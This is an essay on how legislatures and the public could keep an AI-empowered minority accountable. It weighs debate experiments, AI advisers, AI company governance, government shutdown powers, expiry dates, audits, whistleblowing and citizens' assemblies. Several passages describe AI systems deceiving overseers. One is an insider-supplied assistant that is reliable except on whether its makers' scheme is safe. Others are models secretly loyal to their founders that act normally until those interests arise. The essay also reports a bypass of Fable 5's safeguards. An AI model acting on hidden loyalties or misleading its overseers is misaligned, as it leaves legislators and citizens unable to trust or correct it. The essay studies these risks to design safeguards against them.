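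Competitors can all keep quiet about a shared flaw without ever speaking to each other. Suppose two companies compete for a pension contract worth £100 million to the winner, and each has an even chance. One of them finds a flaw in its rival's scheme. Revealing it might raise the company's chance of winning to 90%, and so its expected gain from £50 million to £90 million. Then it finds a second flaw, which both schemes share. If it reveals this one, parliament drops both schemes and the company gets nothing. Each company will therefore be good at exposing flaws in its rival's scheme but say nothing about flaws that its own scheme shares.

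In *A model of expertise* (2001), the economists Vijay Krishna and John Morgan model a decision-maker advised by perfectly informed experts who each want to sway the decision. If two experts are biased in the same direction, consulting both is never better than consulting one. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, though the decision-maker still doesn't learn everything they know.

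Members of an enhanced minority could compete with each other for money and status and still agree that they, rather than the unenhanced, should be in charge. Parliament might then hear brilliant arguments about which company's AI should manage pensions, without anyone questioning whether an AI should manage them at all. To hear that challenge, it would need a critic who stood to gain from keeping AI out of pension management.

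### Giving overseers an AI of their own

The overseers could also try to narrow the gap. Parliament's economists could have an AI search the forty thousand pages for contradictions, rerun the forecasts with different birth rates and explain the main risks in two pages. Their AI might not need to be as good as the insiders', since finding a mistake can be much easier than designing a scheme.

The result from Elasky and colleagues fits this idea, because it depended on whether the critic was better than the judge. But their critic was the same model that gave the answers, so we can't tell from their experiment how far the public's AI could fall behind before it stopped being useful.

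Help from an AI isn't always enough either. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, people read a debate and then discussed it with two more AIs, one on each side. Their accuracy went from 54.3% to 57.1%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The checks on the Riemann proof are more encouraging. Sutherland and Rubinstein both ran theirs with Claude Code, a programming tool from Anthropic, the company whose proof they were checking. That would normally be a serious conflict of interest, but it mattered little here because other people could repeat the checks with different programs and would have noticed if Claude had given a false report. Parliament could likewise use an AI it doesn't trust for any task where Parliament can verify the answer.

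Checking a result can take resources that only the people being checked have. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the mathematician behind Xena tried to compile them and ran out of memory. He succeeded only after Anthropic gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### When the insiders supply the assistant

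Parliament might likewise have to ask the three hundred for an AI good enough to read their own scheme. Parliament couldn't independently verify most of the answers it got about the scheme. It would then be like people with a single adviser, and data from Rahman and colleagues suggest what could happen. People ended up right about 84% of the time when the adviser argued for the truth, but about 37% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer. Even among people who were right at first, only 49.3% were still right after a mistaken adviser argued against them.

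If people kept reacting like this, their accuracy would depend on how often the adviser was right, which we can call a:

accuracy = 0.84 × a + 0.37 × (1 − a)

An adviser who is right half the time leaves people at about 60% accuracy, as in the experiment. One who is right 90% of the time brings them to about 79%, above the 70% people reached after a debate. Parliament would therefore have good reason to rely on a supplied assistant for most purposes.

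But the insiders wouldn't need the assistant to mislead anyone often. It could give excellent answers about tax law and migration for years, and be wrong only about whether their scheme was safe. Parliament's accuracy on that question would fall to 37%, and the assistant's good record would make people less inclined to check.

This could happen even if the insiders don't intend it, because an assistant built from the same AI that designed the scheme could overlook the same mistakes. An AI from a competing company would reduce both the deliberate and the accidental risk, unless that company hoped to sell parliament a similar scheme.

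## Arrangements that could keep an enhanced minority answerable

Parliament wouldn't have to borrow the insiders' assistant if it had secured a good AI of its own before the insiders designed their scheme. It would also be safer if it could stop the scheme without understanding it first. People have already tried versions of both safeguards. The closest current example of an enhanced minority is the staff of the leading AI companies, who can use stronger models than the public can.

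### The model Anthropic held back

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic let its staff start using an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview. It had first spent 24 hours checking that the model wouldn't damage the company's systems. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help.

On 7 April the company announced that it wouldn't release the model generally. Instead, it gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that attackers would want that ability as much as defenders. The model had already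 found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. By June the partners had found more than 10,000, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

Those are good reasons, but Anthropic made the decision itself. It talked to US officials, but its safety policy didn't require it to hold the model back. The company suggested that an independent body might one day be better suited to this kind of work.

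The public soon got access to a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, which the company released on 9 June, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate AI systems watch for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry, and pass them to an older model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Vetted organisations could get the same model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards removed.

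The companion models of November 2026, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, work the same way. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that the public version scored 74.6% on a test of scientific research tasks and the restricted one 75.3%. So outside hacking and biology, anyone who can pay now gets nearly the same ability as a vetted organisation.

Anthropic's staff still had a head start of fifteen weeks, from late February to early June. How much a delay like that matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose the length of job an AI can complete doubles every d months, and insiders get each model m months early. Their AI can then complete jobs longer than the public's by a factor of:

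2^(m ÷ d)

Fifteen weeks is about 3.5 months. If the length of the jobs AI can do doubles every four months, the insiders' AI can do jobs about 1.8 times as long as the public's can, which is a real but limited advantage. If it doubles every month, the same delay lets their AI do jobs about 11 times as long. A head start that seems harmless now could therefore become serious even if nobody holds models back for longer. Rival companies reduce the advantage, since the public can also buy their models.

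### Who can remove the people in charge

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' profits against a public purpose and the interests of people it affects. Before selling shares to the public, it had to disclose who would control it. The table shows the control arrangement described in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

| Who | What they control |
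|---|---|
| The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake | The election and removal of a majority of the directors |
| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Ordinary shareholders | The other 49.9% of those votes |
| Employees other than the co-founders | Votes on a few limited matters |

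If the founders agree, they win any general vote, even if every other shareholder opposes them. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that ordinary shareholders may have little practical influence.

That leaves the trust as the main check. Its trustees include Ben Bernanke (Anthropic), who reviewed the Bank of England's forecasts. The trust has used its power to appoint directors. In April 2026 it chose Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis (Anthropic). Kingston, a business ethics professor, notes that this gave trust-appointed directors a majority. But there seems to be no public case of the trust removing a director or forcing the founders to change course.

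The trust's majority is also less secure than it sounds. According to loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, one of the trust's four board seats was vacant in early October. Its directors therefore held three of the six filled seats, and the chief executive could break a tie. The trustees choose their own successors, and the agreement that governs them isn't public. AI Lab Watch had already complained, in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, that shareholders could apparently overrule or change the trust. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust will run the company only once enough founders have left.

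A board that can dismiss a leader without anyone's permission still needs the staff to keep working afterwards, as OpenAI's history shows. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he hadn't been consistently candid. Nearly all of the roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the biggest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

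OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. A foundation, the successor to the old non-profit, appoints its directors and can replace them. Elon Musk, a co-founder, had sued over the company's move away from its charitable origins. Fortune (2026) reports that a federal jury ruled against him in May 2026, and that former directors testified that Altman had misled them.

Fortune also describes a paper on the "Ben & Jerry's risk". When Unilever bought the ice cream maker in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could override Unilever to protect the brand's social mission. The paper warns that such guardians can hurt investors and still bring about the opposite of what they were supposed to protect.

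None of these arrangements gives the public a vote, so most people affected by these companies have to rely on governments, or on the goodwill of founders and trustees. This isn't a reason to give shareholders more power, since they may want faster progress and fewer precautions. Mill had a similar worry about making officials in India answer to English settlers.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to see the problem. Angelo (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*, quotes him as "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with a concentration of power that happened "almost overnight, almost by accident". He and his co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. The pledge is costly evidence of goodwill, but it doesn't make them easier to remove, because their special share carries votes but no right to profits. They could give away all their money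 and still control 50.1% of the votes.

### The government's off switch

A government can stop an AI company more quickly than a trust can. On 12 June 2026, three days after the release of Fable 5, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. To comply, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer.

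The officials may have had a good reason, but their letter gave no details. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it saw had revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing the problem down. Fortune (2026) reports that the government relaxed the controls about two weeks later.

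The episode is partly encouraging because officials stopped the strongest public model in a day without having to win a technical argument. But such power can also be used for capture. Anthropic wants governments to be able to block unsafe releases under a law that makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The Supreme Court gave Lisa Cook similar protection.

Courts can restrain a government that goes too far. Earlier in 2026 the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a security risk to its supply chain, and a federal court put the label on hold (ASIS International).

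### Spreading the advantage

The most direct response to an enhanced minority is to enhance everyone else. A health service could offer embryo selection to all parents, for example. Israel already pays for IVF for most women until they have two children. Bognar's point about refusals still applies, so free provision would narrow the gap but not close it.

The neuroscientist Rafael Yuste has campaigned for a set of "neurorights", including fair access to brain technology that improves mental abilities. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information that devices collect from it. Two years later its Supreme Court ordered Emotiv, an American company, to delete a former senator's brain data. That case concerned privacy, though, and a right to equal access would oblige somebody to pay for everyone's implants. Writing that rule now would cost little because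 there are no such implants to buy yet.

When the enhancement is AI, the most important arrangement is to give overseers access to it. Rose Hadshar, who studies concentration of power at the research organisation Forethought, told Qureshi that checks and balances evolved for human speeds and abilities and may not survive vast AI workforces. She favours giving several branches of government the best AI systems. If only the executive has them, parliament and the courts will be judging work they can't keep up with.

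Legislatures have done something like this before. In 1974 the US Congress set up the Congressional Budget Office to stop depending on the president's staff for figures. It had also created an Office of Technology Assessment to explain new technology to its members, but it closed that office in 1995 to save money, which suggests that legislatures can give up their own expertise voluntarily.

In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each offered their AI to US government agencies for a dollar, and Anthropic extended its offer to Congress and the courts. These offers leave overseers using an assistant from the companies they may need to check. A stricter rule would let parliament's economists use a company's new model on the day the company's own staff start using it, and require the company to support a rival's model too. Checks such as debate would then be more likely to work, since they seem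 to work best when the gap in capability between overseers and the companies is small.

Safety is the best objection to sharing AI widely. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back because the skill that helps people repair software also helps people attack it. Persson and Savulescu's worry about rare, malicious people applies fully when millions get access at once, but much less when access goes to a few hundred parliamentary staff, whom a company could vet as it vetted its partners. None of the named launch partners was a legislature or a court, though neither would have had much use for a tool that finds software flaws.

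Wider access also won't give people back the leverage they lose if nobody needs their work. According to Hadshar, an AI tool that helps the public organise would help coup plotters do the same.

### Power that runs out by itself

Tucker's rules for central banks already include a narrow mandate. Parliament could add a fixed term for the people in charge and an expiry date for the whole arrangement, so that the insiders' power would end unless parliament voted to renew it.

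If the insiders' power has an expiry date, they must get a law passed to keep it, instead of their opponents having to pass one to end it. Suppose a new law needs the agreement of two houses of parliament and a president, and each is independently 50% likely to favour the insiders. Without an expiry date, the insiders keep their power if any one of the three favours them, so they lose it only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). With an expiry date, they need all three to agree to a renewal, so they lose it 87.5% of the time.

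An expiry date helps with the problem Gibbons raised, that whoever already holds power benefits when neither side can prove its case. If nobody can tell whether the pension scheme is working, it lapses by default, so its designers have to make the case for renewing it.

Governments have long made some powers expire unless a legislature renews them. Since 1689, English and then British law has required Parliament's consent for a peacetime army, and the legislation behind military discipline still lapses unless Parliament renews it. Texas has applied the same rule to its state agencies since 1977, usually reviewing each one every twelve years, and has abolished or merged dozens of them.

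An expiry date lets legislators refuse to renew an institution without understanding how it works, though they may well regret it. Congress gave America's first national bank a twenty-year charter in 1791. When the charter came up for renewal in 1811, the Senate split evenly and the vice-president, George Clinton, cast the deciding vote against it. The government then struggled to pay for the War of 1812, and Congress chartered a second bank in 1816.

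Legislators can also renew expiring powers out of habit. In 2001 the Patriot Act gave American investigators new powers to demand business records. Congress set those powers to expire, but renewed them several times with fairly modest changes. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using them to collect the phone records of most Americans. When the powers came up for renewal again in 2015, Congress used the occasion to end the bulk collection, but only because of the leak.

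The biggest weakness of expiry dates is that the state could come to depend on the insiders' AI. If hospitals, tax offices and the pension system all ran on it, refusing to renew the insiders' licence would shut those services down. Parliament would have to keep an alternative working. It could keep staff who knew how to run the pension system without the AI and have them run part of it that way, even if this cost more every year. Ministers would be tempted to cut that spending because it would seem wasteful until the alternative was needed.

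An expiry date also works only if the power has been delegated, so a government would first have to require the owners of a private AI to get a licence, at least for uses such as managing pensions.

### Letting outsiders look

Some dangers come from insiders hiding information rather than from others being unable to understand it. For instance, an auditor can compare a pension fund's reported assets with its bank accounts without having to understand tens of thousands of pages of documents.

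AI makes a new kind of audit necessary. A company could train a model to be secretly loyal to the company's founders. The model would work normally for parliament until the founders' interests were at stake. Hadshar discusses audits that would look for such loyalties. Auditors would need access to the model itself and probably to its training records, because a well-made secret loyalty wouldn't appear in ordinary use.

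AI companies already disclose quite a lot. Anthropic published more than 240 pages about Mythos Preview, a model it wasn't releasing, and described some reckless things that early versions had done. Outside groups, including government bodies, tested the model. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and bars them from punishing staff who warn about catastrophic risks.

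Employees are often the best source of information about wrongdoing. The economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, journalists 13%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator, 7%. The US government has since started paying people who report financial crimes a share of the fines.

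Companies can make it expensive to speak out. Until 2024, OpenAI told departing staff that they could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise it. It dropped the demand after journalists published the documents.

The number of people who know about a secret matters a great deal. Suppose that each of the three hundred insiders has a 1% chance of reporting serious wrongdoing, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is:

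1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

If AI did most of the work and only ten people knew, the chance that someone would speak out would fall to about 10%. Hadshar describes a company that replaces its employees with AI systems loyal to a few people at the top. Protecting whistleblowers would achieve very little there. Real colleagues also influence one another, so even three hundred people might stay quiet if they all believed in the cause.

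Auditors can come to depend on the people they audit. Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $52 million the year before, more than half of it for work other than auditing, so Andersen had a lot to lose by upsetting its client. Auditors of an enhanced minority might be similarly tempted to go easy on it, and might also need its members' help to understand the material they were auditing.

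Hadshar raises the problem that a check on one group can remove a check on another. A company might secretly design its AI to stop working for a government that tried to seize power, and audits that removed every hidden loyalty would remove that protection too. This is a good reason to have the auditors report to parliament and the courts as well as to ministers, but it hardly justifies letting companies build secret loyalties in the hope that they are the right ones.

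### Citizens chosen by lot

Enhanced people would probably be good at winning elections, or at helping their friends win them. The American philosopher Alexander Guerrero has proposed replacing elected legislators with people chosen at random. Each assembly would have 300 members and deal with one subject, such as pensions. Members would hear from experts before making laws and would serve three-year terms, with a third of the seats changing hands every year.

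Guerrero shares Brennan's worry about voter ignorance, but he concludes that voters can't reward or punish their representatives sensibly, so elections provide much less accountability than they seem to. Organised interests do follow politics, and they help the candidates who suit them. A lottery has no campaigns to fund, and nobody can cultivate the winners for years beforehand because nobody knows who they will be. Members who deal with only one subject also have time to learn about it.

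Assemblies like this have mostly given advice so far, leaving the politicians who called them to decide whether to act on it. In Ireland, 99 randomly chosen citizens and a judge as chair recommended much more liberal abortion laws in 2017. Politicians put the question to a referendum in 2018, and 66% voted to remove the constitutional ban. In France, President Macron promised to pass on 150 citizens' proposals on climate change "without filter", then dropped or weakened many of them.

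Kogelmann (2026), in *Sortition and cognitive ability*, examines an objection to sortition that people rarely raise openly. Guerrero has heard it after talks, from listeners who think that "ordinary people aren't smart enough" to make policy. Kogelmann thinks some versions of the objection are implausibly strong, but he defends the qualified claim that replacing elected officials with citizens of lower average cognitive ability would make government worse. He thinks this should affect how promising we consider sortition, but he doesn't consider it a decisive reason to reject it.

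He is probably right that there is some difference. Swedish researchers found that politicians had scored higher on average than everyone else on military entrance tests. How much this matters depends on the task. Suppose that following the insiders' scheme takes an IQ of 115, and that elected members average 115 while the public averages 100, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups. Then about 150 of 300 elected members could follow the scheme, but only about 48 of 300 randomly chosen citizens could. Those 48 might still be enough if they could explain it to the others.

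Now suppose that understanding the scheme takes an IQ of 160. On average, fewer than one of the elected members could follow it, and practically none of the citizens could. Kogelmann's objection is therefore most serious when the gap in intelligence is moderate. When the gap is radical, replacing citizens with cleverer politicians gains almost nothing, so the choice between them has to depend on something else, such as which group the insiders would find harder to win over.

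A citizens' assembly of three hundred people would be small enough for the insiders' AI to study each member and adapt its arguments. Whoever chose the witnesses could also steer the result, since people who hear from a single adviser tend to follow that adviser even when the adviser is wrong. Members wouldn't face re-election, so the public would have no way to punish them. The political theorist Cristina Lafont objects that everyone else would have to defer to them.

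Giving the assembly a smaller job would avoid much of this. It could leave the design of pensions to parliament and decide only whether to renew the insiders' licence, or how much risk pensioners should bear. Members would need to know what they wanted and whether they had heard a convincing case, but not how the scheme interacts with the bond market. If they weren't convinced, they could say no. Parliament could pick the members a few days before they met and let the scheme's critics choose half of the witnesses, so the insiders would have little time to influence the members and no control over what they heard.

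### What has to come first

Many of these arrangements can work only if the people they would restrict agree to them or fail to stop them. Those people have less reason to resist a limit, and less ability to defeat it, before they have much power. Anthropic's founders planned to take their special share just before outsiders could buy any stock. Outsiders could refuse to invest on those terms, but those who bought shares could never outvote the founders.

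| Arrangement | Does it need overseers who understand the work? | Is the power to refuse or remove enough? | Must it come before the gap opens? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enhancement for everyone | No | No, someone has to supply it | Yes for embryo selection, which can't help people already born |
| Strong AI for parliament and courts | Yes, though it also helps them understand | No | Yes, or the insiders may be the only supplier |
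| Narrow mandate | Yes, to notice subtle breaches | No | Yes |
| Fixed terms | No, a calendar is enough | Yes, if someone can enforce them | Yes |
| Expiry unless renewed | Only to refuse wisely | Yes, while an alternative still works | Yes |
| Audits and disclosure | Yes, except for simple theft or lying | No | Yes for training records, which insiders could destroy |
| Whistleblower protection | Someone outside must understand the report | No | Yes, while enough people still know what is going on |
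| Citizens' assembly that makes laws | Yes | No | Preferably |
| Citizens' assembly that can refuse renewal | Only to refuse wisely | Yes, while an alternative still works | Yes |
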